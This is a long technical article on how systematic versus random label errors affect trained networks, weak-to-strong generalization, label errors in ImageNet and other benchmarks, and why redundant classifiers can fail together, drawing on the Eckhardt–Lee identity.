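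Lim and colleagues note that the deer labelled "horse" look like moose, and suggest that such images may not belong in any of the dataset's classes. A zoologist would accept "deer" for a moose, but a worker looking at a blurry 32-by-32-pixel picture of a large, long-legged animal probably would not. As with the child on the billboard, the clean label depends on what the class is meant to cover, but the networks learned the workers' label in either case.

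### Clustered noise against boundary noise

Lim and colleagues built an artificial noise from these observations. Cluster-based noise picks random centres within each class on the map and gives every image within a fixed radius the label of the nearest other class. Inside each circle all the labels are wrong, so each circle is a consistently mislabelled region on the map, similar in spirit to the worst-case noise of Oyen and colleagues. They compared it with boundary noise, which mainly flips images near the border between two classes, on the assumption that people mislabel ambiguous images most often. At equal noise rates, the accuracy on clean test images was:

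| Dataset and noise rate | Ordinary training, boundary | Ordinary training, clustered | LRA-Diffusion, boundary | LRA-Diffusion, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 35% | 84.40% | 75.44% | 97.12% | 91.74% |
| CIFAR-10, 70% | 46.59% | 27.22% | 47.17% | 18.60% |
| CIFAR-100, 35% | 63.42% | 46.17% | 77.86% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-100, 70% | 47.13% | 17.48% | 57.18% | 11.76% |

LRA-Diffusion handles noisy labels by using the labels of similar images, with similarity measured by CLIP. It was the most accurate of the existing methods at 35% noise but did worse than ordinary training at 70% clustered noise. All six methods that Lim and colleagues tested lost accuracy under clustered noise in every setting.

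A network that learned the wrong labels in every circle, and made no other mistakes, would score 65% at a noise rate of 35%, and 30% at a rate of 70%. Networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 scored 75% and 27%. At the lower rate, they must have avoided learning some of the wrong labels. The correct labels around a small circle may outweigh the wrong ones inside it, and another network may not be able to distinguish the images in a circle on CLIP's map from those outside it. At the higher rate, few correct labels remained to outweigh the wrong ones.

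The remedy that Lim and colleagues propose also depends on the size of the mislabelled group. LRA-Diffusion takes one label from an image's 10 to 50 nearest neighbours, which may all lie inside the circle. Their version combines the labels of the 100 nearest neighbours, so that correct labels from outside the circle count too. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 35% clustered noise rose from 50.34% to 58.80%, while the gain on CIFAR-10 was 1.03 points. This can't work if the mislabelled group is larger than the neighbourhood, as it would be in a dataset with thousands of scooter riders.

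Real annotators would probably cause smaller losses than these at the same noise rate. Under cluster-based noise every error belongs to a cluster, but in CIFAR-10N some of the errors that networks learned lay near class boundaries, and networks did not learn many other errors as rules.

### When patterned errors did less damage

*Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) appears to reach the opposite result. The researchers searched Google Images for the class names in two datasets, Mini-ImageNet, with 100 everyday classes, and Stanford Cars, with 196 classes defined by make, model and year. Three to five workers checked whether each picture's label was correct, judging 212,588 pictures in total. The researchers then replaced between 5% and 80% of the clean training images with mislabelled pictures from the search, keeping their wrong labels. For comparison, they flipped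 labels uniformly at the same rates, and they tested every network on the same clean images.

The table gives the best accuracy reached during training, averaged over ten noise levels from 0% to 80%. MentorMix, the training method that Jiang and colleagues proposed, gives less weight to examples that are hard to fit and blends pairs of images, along with their labels.

| Dataset and training | Ordinary, uniform noise | Ordinary, web noise | MentorMix, uniform noise | MentorMix, web noise |
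|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 82.3% | 81.6% | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% | 67.7% | 83.6% |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | 70.0% | 82.4% | 78.2% | 86.9% |

Under ordinary training, web noise did less harm than uniform noise in three of the four rows. The exception means little, because the fine-tuned networks had already trained on ImageNet, from which the Mini-ImageNet classes come. *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020) reports that, at a noise rate of 60% on Stanford Cars, a network scored 66% with web noise and 9% with uniform noise. In theory, an averaging network with 196 classes tolerates uniform noise up to 99.5%, but Stanford Cars has only about 42 training images per class, so only about 17 are correctly labelled at this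 noise rate.

This result probably differs from that of Lim and colleagues largely because different kinds of images are mislabelled. A uniform flip might label a Honda Civic as a Ford pickup. That label conflicts with the labels of other Civics, and the test set contains Civics. A search for "ladybug" also returns flies and other insects for which the dataset has no class. Every fly in the training data is then labelled "ladybug", so a network can learn the error as a rule. The test set contains no flies, so the rule doesn't lower test accuracy.

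The finding that web noise was less harmful therefore applies only to the inputs in the test set. A pedestrian detector trained on search results might learn to label shop mannequins as pedestrians, and a test set without shop windows would not reveal the error. Two detectors trained this way could both mistake the same mannequin for a pedestrian.

Jiang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which may also be partly right. Web pictures resemble the correct images more than randomly relabelled ones, so a network can still learn something useful from them. From a fly labelled "ladybug", for example, it can learn to separate insects from trucks. Some of the web errors may also involve two classes in the dataset. Jiang and Yang mention that people confuse the Honda Civic and the Honda Accord more often in pictures taken from the side than from the front. This is the kind of instance-dependent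 noise that can form a consistently mislabelled region.

The comparison noise differs as well. Jiang and colleagues compared web noise with uniform flips, while Lim and colleagues compared clustered noise with boundary noise, and neither experiment included the other's patterned noise. Their results therefore don't conflict:

| | Lim and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | new label on the same image | new image under the same label |
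| True class of the mislabelled images | in the dataset | often missing from the dataset |
| Compared with | boundary noise | uniform noise |
| Similar images in the test set | yes | often none |
| Patterned noise was | more harmful | less harmful |

Jiang and colleagues also found web noise harder to remove, and MentorMix reversed the order of uniform and web noise on Mini-ImageNet. In training from scratch, it raised average accuracy by 12.6 points under uniform noise but only 2.1 points under web noise. The gain was probably smaller under web noise because a network easily fits a fly labelled "ladybug" if the other flies carry the same label, a problem that also hampers Co-Teaching and DivideMix.

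Early stopping may not help either. Under uniform noise, accuracy peaked early in training and then fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels, with larger falls at higher noise rates. Under web noise the fall was much smaller, and on Stanford Cars it was close to zero. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn general patterns first on such data, because the wrong images come from an unlimited range of classes and are hard to learn from. Alternatively, the networks may have learned some wrong labels as rules while they learned the correct ones, so no separate phase of memorisation followed. Peak and final accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but exclusion probabilities could.

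### Labels written by a weaker model

A model that writes labels makes systematic errors. The model trained on those labels, usually called the student, copies some of its teacher's errors but not others.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on correct labels, let it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They described the small model's errors as instance-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Their measure was the performance gap recovered,

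PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the large model's performance after training on correct labels. A student that copies its teacher exactly scores 0. If a teacher is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 80%, a student with 70% accuracy scores 0.5. On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. With an extra loss term that rewarded confident answers it recovered nearly 80%. Recovery was particularly poor when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

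Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved when a student must improve on its teacher. They considered models that predict a number, measured by mean squared error. Think of each model as a point, with the mean squared difference between two models as the squared distance between their points. The student can only reach the points in some set V, and training moves it to the point in V closest to the teacher. Suppose that the truth is also in V and that V is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Moving the student along the line toward the truth then keeps it in V, so this can't bring it closer to the teacher. The angle at the student's point, between the teacher and the truth, is therefore at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

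student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the mean squared difference between the student and the teacher. If the teacher's error is 5 and the student can't reproduce the labels more closely than a misfit of 4, the student's error is at most 1. The misfit is the part of the teacher's answers that the student failed to learn. If the student can reproduce the labels perfectly, the misfit is zero and the student has the same error as its teacher.

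This result requires a convex set. The set is convex if developers train only the last linear layer of a network, but not, in general, if they train all of it. When the truth lies slightly outside V, or the student has a limited number of labels, the inequality holds up to extra error terms. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification with cross-entropy. For sets that are not convex, they proved a similar result for combinations of k student models, with an error term that vanishes as k grows.

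### Which errors the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split the teacher's error into two parts. One part is an error that the student can represent, in the sense that some setting of its weights would reproduce it. The other part is an error that no setting would reproduce. With P for the first part, Q for the second (both as mean squares), and A for the error that the student would make even with correct labels,

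teacher's error = P + Q, and student's error = A + P.

The student inherits P in full and filters out Q. The identity holds for squared loss and a student that finds the closest fit within a linear set of functions. Li and Cai illustrate it with two worlds in which the teachers have the same average error and A is 2:

| | P, inherited | Q, filtered out | Teachers' error | Students' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
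| World 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| World 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

In World 2 the students end up worse than their teachers, although the teachers are exactly as accurate as in World 1.

For the pedestrian detectors, this suggests that a more capable student is not always safer. Suppose a small teacher model labels every person on a scooter as background. A student whose representation has no direction for scooters can't express that rule and may filter out much of the error, while a student that recognises scooters well can express the rule exactly and inherits the error. If the student can represent everything, A and Q are both zero and it copies its teacher completely.

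GPT-4 did not copy its teacher completely, so this linear model is incomplete. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer regularisation as an explanation. They analysed a linear teacher and a linear student, each trained with a penalty on large weights. If the teacher's penalty was at or above its best value, the student never beat the teacher. If the teacher's penalty was too weak, the student could do better with a suitable penalty of its own. Plausibly, a teacher with too weak a penalty has fitted random noise in its training labels, which the student's penalty then smooths away. They also describe a second mechanism, in which a student whose penalty is better matched to the task can beat even an optimally trained teacher.

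Burns and colleagues warned that their setup might make it unusually easy for large models to avoid copying a small model's mistakes, because the large models may not have learned features that represent those mistakes. Future models will probably have clear internal representations of human behaviour, including human mistakes, and so might imitate those mistakes easily. In Li and Cai's terms, more of the supervisor's error would move from Q to P.

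Comparing a student with its teacher does not reveal which errors it inherited. Li and Cai constructed two cases with identical inputs, teacher labels and student outputs, but different truths. The teacher's error is 3.25 and the student's 4.25 in one case, and 11.25 and 8.25 in the other. The misfit between student and teacher is 1 in both, so it does not predict the student's gain in this setting, where the student can't represent the truth. Without any correct labels, no procedure for deciding whether the student improved can be right more than half the time in both cases. A moderate number of correct labels can be enough to decide. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data. In one constructed set of teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured.

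In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) measured how much the wrong labels harmed the performance of recent language models. Small "teacher" models answered multiple-choice questions, and larger models of the same family trained on their answers. The filter in the fifth column is a small network that predicts from the teacher's internal activations whether an answer is correct. It was trained on a different set of questions with known answers.

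| Student and teacher | Teacher | Student before training | Teacher's labels, unfiltered | Teacher's labels, filtered | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, taught by OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, taught by Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, taught by Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

These students were far more accurate than their teachers before training on any labels, so training on correct labels is a better baseline than the teachers' accuracy. Unfiltered labels gave the OLMo2 student 12% of the improvement that correct labels would have given, and the larger Qwen3 student 87%. Filtering brought both close to 100%, which suggests that wrong labels caused most of the shortfall.

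Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried a simpler filter, which kept only the answers on which two weak models agreed. It helped the OLMo2 students, but the three largest Qwen3 students did worse than with unfiltered labels. The filter favours easy questions, from which students learn less, and it can't remove a wrong answer that both weak models give.

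## Label errors in ImageNet and other test sets

Developers leave test images out of training, so a model that repeats the annotators' wrong label for one of them can't have memorised that label. Either it has learned the error as a rule, or it confuses the same classes that people do. To count these repeated errors, researchers first need to know which test labels are wrong.

### Five workers per suspicious label

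Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a model to find likely errors. For each test example, the model estimated the probability of every class without having trained on that example. Confident learning, a method for auditing labels, uses these probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong. It then flags that many examples, starting with those whose recorded label has the lowest probability compared with the best alternative. For ImageNet they used the 50,000 validation images, because the labels of the real test set are secret. Using a ResNet-50 as the model, they flagged 5,440 images.

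Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged example. For the two largest datasets, they judged only a random sample of the flagged examples. Workers saw each example next to sample images of two classes, the recorded one and the model's best guess, and could choose either class, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose the recorded class.

| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed as wrong | Estimated error rate |
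|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 of 275 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 of 2,235 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | 2,360 | 458 of 2,360 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (validation) | 5,440 | 2,916 of 5,440 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93 | 82 of 93 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | 1,310 | 725 of 1,310 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 | 3.90% |
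| AudioSet | 307 | 275 of 307 | 1.35% |

The average error rate across the test sets is 3.3%, with each set weighted equally. This is a lower bound, because nobody had yet checked the examples that confident learning did not flag. The workers confirmed about half of the flagged labels as wrong, so treating every flagged label as an error would have roughly doubled the count.

To estimate how many label errors the method had missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, one flagged (where there was one) and one unflagged from each class. They spent an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with the workers' five. They judged 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. Since 89% of the validation images were unflagged, the errors among them add about 14 percentage points to the original 6%, and Northcutt and colleagues conclude that closer to 20% of ImageNet's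 validation labels are wrong.

More than half of the errors in the unflagged group (9.1 of the 16.0 points) are images that show both the recorded class and the model's guess. Their recorded labels are incomplete but not false. Leaving these images out and weighting the experts' figures by group size gives an error rate of about 9%.

### Does a larger network copy more of the annotators' errors?

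For 1,428 of the flagged ImageNet images, a majority of workers chose the model's guess over the recorded label. Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 published models on these images against both the wrong labels and the corrected ones. NASNet-large ranked 1st with the wrong labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 rose from 34th to 1st.

| Model | Library | Gives the wrong recorded label | Gives the corrected label | Rank, recorded labels | Rank, corrected labels |
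|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | Keras | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
| ResNet-152 | PyTorch | 15.3% | 70.5% | 5 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14.9% | 66.8% | 9 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| ResNet-34 | PyTorch | 13.2% | 72.6% | 21 | 5 |
| AlexNet | PyTorch | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 | 34 |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | PyTorch | 9.7% | 63.7% | 32 | 32 |
| ResNet-18 | PyTorch | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |

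Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks have enough capacity to learn the annotators' systematic errors, while smaller ones learn only the main patterns. They add that researchers may have chosen newer architectures partly because they scored well on these same noisy validation labels. A third possible explanation is that correcting the test labels makes them differ from the labels the networks trained on. Northcutt and colleagues don't distinguish among the three.

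Their scores only partly support the explanation by size. Among the ResNets, accuracy on the corrected labels mostly falls as depth increases, but among the plain VGG networks it rises, from 70.4% with 11 layers to 72.3% with 19. SqueezeNet, one of the smallest networks in the comparison, ranks near the bottom on both sets of labels because it reproduces few of the annotators' errors but makes many others. ResNet-18 is also nearly nine points ahead of every other model, including ResNet-34, and a modest difference in size can't easily explain that gap.

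The way the images were selected may explain part of the pattern. An image is among the 1,428 only if the flagging network predicted a class other than the given label and most workers agreed with its choice. The set therefore leaves out mislabeled images for which the network predicted the given label or another class that most workers rejected. This gives an advantage to models that resemble the flagging network. The two versions of ResNet-50, which have the same architecture but come from different software libraries, are 26 places apart. The twelve best models on the corrected labels all came from PyTorch, as one would expect if the flagging network did too. Workers also favored the network's guess more than experts did, accepting it as the correction for 24.7% of the flagged images that both groups reviewed, compared with 17.7% for experts.

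Correcting the labels hardly changes the ranking over the whole test set, since the 1,428 images make up only 2.9% of those with a clear label. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if this share rose to about 9%. That figure looks too low. ResNet-50 is normally about six points more accurate on ImageNet, and an advantage of 9 to 16 points for ResNet-18 on 9% of the images can't make up for a six-point deficit on the rest. By their own formula, the crossing point should be nearer 30% or 40%.

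Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the validation images of 625 ImageNet classes without depending on a ResNet-50 and tested 13 models. EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels, ranked first on both the original and the corrected labels. On the 1,894 images that show a single ImageNet class other than the recorded one, it ranked 12th, with 26.8% accuracy. InternVL3.5, a language model that also accepts images, ranked first on these images with 39.0%, although it was 11th overall.

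Size can't explain this reversal, because GPT-4o, presumably far larger than EVA-02, came second on the mislabelled images. Whether a model learned from ImageNet's labels matters more. A version of DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels, scored 36.0% when it matched images to class names, while a larger version scored only 27.1% when it copied the labels of the most similar ImageNet training images. The annotation tool showed people a model's top 20 guesses, which may have biased the comparison towards similar models. The results still support the view that networks learn annotators' errors from the training labels, and that using a small network doesn't prevent this.

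### How far the relabelling studies agree

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had already relabelled the validation set using a different method. They collected possible labels from six models and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. For each of the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged whether the proposed classes were present. The resulting labels, called ReaL, allow several classes per image, and 3,163 images have no label.

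The most thorough relabeling of ImageNet so far is ReImageNet (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*). Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that a viewer would notice at once. They could revise the class definitions as they worked, because the original ones often didn't match the images. By this count, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. A third of the images show more than one class.

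*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared ReaL and ReImageNet, two relabellings of ImageNet. Excluding unsure cases, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong according to ReaL and 11.1% according to ReImageNet. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. These figures imply that both reject the original label on about 6% of images, and at least one rejects it on about 20%. The range of published error rates therefore partly reflects disagreement about what the images show.

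Earlier corrections differed even more. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed in more than one study, but that all the reviewers agreed on the labels for only 33% of the whole set. They attribute the disagreement to differing interpretations of vague class definitions. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and further checking can't settle which one a photograph shows.

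Test sets built from ImageNet's classes also contain label errors. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many by taking images on which two very different models predicted the same class and counting how often that class differed from the label. For ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified, they estimated that at least 433 of the 7,500 images (5.8%) were mislabeled. The method assumes that the two models are no more likely to share a mistake on these images than on ordinary ones, which is doubtful for images chosen because a model misclassified them. Guo's human check put ImageNet-A's error rate at 10%, about the same as ImageNet's.

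### Wrong answers in current benchmarks

Benchmark developers often make a test harder by keeping only the examples that current models fail. Guo simulated this with 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet. All 66 gave an answer other than the recorded label on 1,892 validation images, and 61% of those labels were wrong. Only 11% of the images had one correctly labelled object that no model recognised, which is the kind of example the developers of a hard benchmark want. Label errors also distort measurements of how often models fail together, since many apparent shared failures are caused by wrong labels. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts reviewed the remaining mistakes of top ImageNet models and likewise found that roughly half were not genuine mistakes.

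Similar errors have since turned up in tests of language models. In SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs real software, and test cases are run on the result. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the benchmark focused on 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions. Even if all the other problems are sound, that is 16% of the benchmark. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI published a corrected version of its set of very difficult mathematics problems after finding errors in 42% of them.

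Both corrections concern answer keys that can penalise models for correct answers. Developers tend to notice these errors because a strong model keeps failing a problem and someone eventually looks at it. When a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, it passes, so developers have no failure to investigate. OpenAI's audit also found that frontier models had seen some SWE-bench problems during training. A model that remembers the reference solution could pass a test that rejects other correct solutions.

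### Why a learned error scores as correct

A test works like a comparator between the model and the recorded label, so it misses matching failures of the two.

Let e be the model's true error rate and ε the noise rate of the test labels. Let B be the share of examples on which both model and label are wrong, and M the share on which they are also wrong in the same way. The model disagrees with the label when exactly one of them is wrong, or when both are wrong and differ. The first case has probability e + ε − 2B and the second B − M, so

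measured error = e + ε − B − M.

With two classes, B and M are equal. If labels are flipped at random, the model and the label are both wrong on a share eε of the examples, and the formula becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)e, which preserves the ranking of classifiers. If the label errors follow the same pattern as the model's errors, B and M can be as large as e.

Suppose the 100,000 test patches include 2,100 people on scooters, and the annotators labeled 95% of these riders as background, as they did in the training data. One detector classifies every rider as background and everything else correctly, while the other makes no mistakes.

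| Detector | True error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| misses every person on a scooter | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| makes no mistakes | 0% | 2.0% |

A developer who trusts the test would install the first detector. A larger test set labelled in the same way would only make the measurement more precise. Training and test sets often share their errors because developers usually collect one dataset and split it. ImageNet's creators built its validation set later but, according to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), used the same procedure as for the training set.

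That procedure produced patterned errors. Workers saw an image and a class name and only had to confirm that the object was there, without seeing alternatives. As a result, according to Kisel and colleagues' 2024 article, the class "tiger cat", meant for striped domestic cats, contains many tigers in both the training and validation sets, although "tiger" is also a class. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, classified 23.8% of the "tiger cat" training images as tigers. If the two classes are about the same size, roughly one tiger in five is labelled "tiger cat". An averaging network would therefore classify most tigers as "tiger", and be marked wrong on validation images of tigers labelled "tiger cat". Repeating the error would improve its score only if it could recognise which tigers were likely to have that label.

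Beyer and colleagues found evidence that networks learn quirks of the labelling procedure. They calculated how often a model would match the recorded label if it picked at random among the classes present in an image. For images labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, it would match 29.9% of the time. Two of the best networks then available scored 71.1%. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned which of several correct answers the procedure would record, and that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from learning this.

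According to Volkov and colleagues, the recorded label usually comes from the search term used to find the image, and often isn't the most prominent object. This in effect answers the objection that a random choice is too low a standard because the computer may simply be the most prominent object. The labels in this example are incomplete rather than wrong, but a network that can learn which correct label people record can presumably also learn which wrong one they record.

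ImageNet's training and validation sets don't always share their errors. Kisel and colleagues report that the "canoe" class contains mostly canoes and many kayaks in the training set, but only kayaks in the validation set. A network that learned the main pattern of the training images would score badly on this class, which would at least make the mismatch detectable.

### Missing objects in driving data

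In the datasets used to train and test driving systems, the most common label error is a missing object. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had people search four standard datasets for every visible object. At least eleven annotators then judged the class of each one. The percentages below are the number of errors divided by the number of objects in the original labels. The strict count includes only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and whose class was supported by at least 80% of the annotators' judgements.

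| Dataset | Missing objects, all | Missing objects, strict count | Wrong class, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 57.4% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

KITTI's high figure includes areas that the original annotators had marked "don't care", so much of it reflects a choice about what to label. The omissions still follow a pattern, since most of the missing objects are small, partly hidden or crowded together. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports correcting 97 KITTI images and adding 430 objects, 425 of them cars, mostly hidden behind something, far away or cut off by the edge of the image.

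*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports a recheck of 1,497 KITTI images with 896 labelled pedestrians. The number of errors was between 4% and 76% of the number of labelled pedestrians, depending on how large a pedestrian had to appear in the image to be counted and how sure the annotators were. A developer who needs to detect people at a distance has to use the higher end of the range.

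A detector trained on images with unlabelled pedestrians learns to treat such figures as background. In the test data, detecting an unlabelled pedestrian counts as a false alarm, unless the test ignores that area, and missing one carries no penalty. Penquitt and colleagues found that correcting the labels changed the detectors' scores but left their ranking largely the same. This is reassuring for someone choosing between detectors, but the ranking would also be stable if all the detectors had learned to ignore the same people.

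Developers may not find these errors in their ordinary work. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* lists a missing feedback loop among the problems practitioners described, because without systematic review the same annotation errors recur from one version of a dataset to the next. If a company trains both detectors on one version and tests them on the next, both can miss the same half-hidden pedestrian without being marked wrong.

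## Why two channels make the same mistake: the argument and its limits

When two detectors have learned to ignore the same half-hidden pedestrian, their comparator has nothing to report. The usual explanation blames patterned label errors and treats random ones as harmless. The argument behind it has four premises:

1. Each channel learns the most probable recorded label for every kind of input.
2. Random flips leave the most probable recorded label correct.
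3. Consistent mislabelling makes the most probable recorded label wrong in some region of inputs.
4. Both channels learn from labels that the same process produced.

If premises 1, 3 and 4 hold, both channels are wrong throughout the region, and they give the same wrong answer because the region has one most probable label. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that random flips cause no failures, and therefore no shared failures. The reasoning is valid, but the weaker half of the argument is the claim that random flips are harmless, and the conclusion that *only* systematic noise makes channels fail together depends on that claim.

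### Where each premise holds

Premise 1 holds for an averaging network but not for an interpolating one, whose answers can be wrong about as often as the labels of similar inputs. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), networks were trained on different samples of a dataset in which each label had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random class. More noise increased the variance, which measures how much the outputs of separately trained networks differ. If these networks had learned the most probable label, the random labels should have changed their answers very little. The extra variance helps redundancy, since a comparator can catch errors that differ between networks.

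Premise 2 holds when random flips stay below the noise thresholds and the dataset contains enough similar examples. For rare inputs, random flips can make even averaging channels fail in the same way. At 30% noise, for example, 78 in 1,000 small groups of images had the wrong majority label. Using separate labels for each channel would cut the shared mistakes to about 6 groups in 1,000 (0.078 squared).

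Premise 3 is true almost by definition, but it does not establish that a network will learn the region's wrong label. Lim and colleagues' networks learned the wrong label for moose-like deer labelled "horse", but a network may not learn it if the region is small and correctly labelled neighbours outweigh it. The premise also applies beyond faulty guidelines, since one-sided flips can make the most probable label wrong for uncertain images.

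Premise 4 can hold even when the channels use different datasets. If two companies follow the same guideline, and so leave out people on scooters, their datasets will have the same mislabelled region. Datasets labelled under separate guidelines can also share errors, because people share misconceptions, like those of the CIFAR-100N workers about pine trees and shrews.

The step from "both wrong" to "the same wrong answer" also relies on premise 4. If one guideline labels scooter riders as background and the other labels them as cyclists, both detectors fail on every rider, but their outputs differ, so the comparator catches the failure.

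### The Eckhardt–Lee identity

In the 1980s, engineers considered making flight-control software more reliable by having several teams write the same program independently and combining the programs' outputs by vote. In a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked whether such programs would also fail independently. Their model applies to neural networks if training runs replace programming teams and the annotation guideline replaces the specification.

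Let θ(x) be the share of all possible versions that fail on input x. Eckhardt and Lee call it the intensity of coincident errors. Pick two versions independently and at random. On a given input, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var[θ(x)].

The last step is the definition of variance. E[θ(x)] is the average failure rate of one version, so its square would be the joint failure rate if versions failed independently. The variance is the excess over that rate, and it can't be negative. Versions therefore fail independently only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Eckhardt and Lee considered this unlikely in most applications, because some inputs are harder than others.

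Two similar coins illustrate the point. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If one condition is chosen at random for both coins, each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of throws, instead of the 25% that independence predicts. The difference arises because the coins share the condition, even though neither influences the other.

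Even versions that rarely fail can fail together far more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they assumed a distribution they thought reasonable. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Their figures imply that two versions fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, roughly 150 times as often as independence predicts. A majority vote would need seventeen versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

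The identity gives an average over all pairs of versions. A particular pair may do better, and Eckhardt and Lee note that two versions might fail on entirely different inputs. The identity also includes coincident failures in which the versions give different wrong answers. If θ_j(x) is the probability that a version gives the wrong answer j on input x, the probability that both versions give the same wrong answer is the average of Σ_j θ_j(x)² over inputs. This equals E[θ(x)²] only if each input has a single possible wrong answer.

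### Three percent noise in three forms

Take ten equally common image classes, as in CIFAR-10, and let the task be to say whether an image shows an animal or an object. With two labels, every coincident failure is a matching failure. Suppose every image has an undisputed true label and 3% of the recorded labels are wrong, in one of three ways:

- every image has a 3% chance of carrying the wrong label;
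- 30% of cats, chosen at random, carry the label "object";
- every kitten carries the label "object", because the annotators took kittens for soft toys. Kittens make up 30% of the cats and so 3% of all images, and the channels can recognise them.

Two averaging channels make no mistakes on the images with scattered flips, and none on the cats, since 70% of cat labels are still right. Both misclassify every kitten, and kittens make up 3% of all inputs.

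For interpolating channels, assume the ideal case, in which each acts as an independent sampler trained on its own separately labelled data. Each channel is then wrong on 3% of inputs in all three cases, but the overlap differs:

| Wrong labels | Both wrong, averaging channels | Both wrong, interpolating channels | Comparator reports a difference, interpolating channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of all images, at random | 0% | 0.09% | 5.82% |
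| 30% of cats, at random | 0% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| every kitten | 3% | 3% | 0% |

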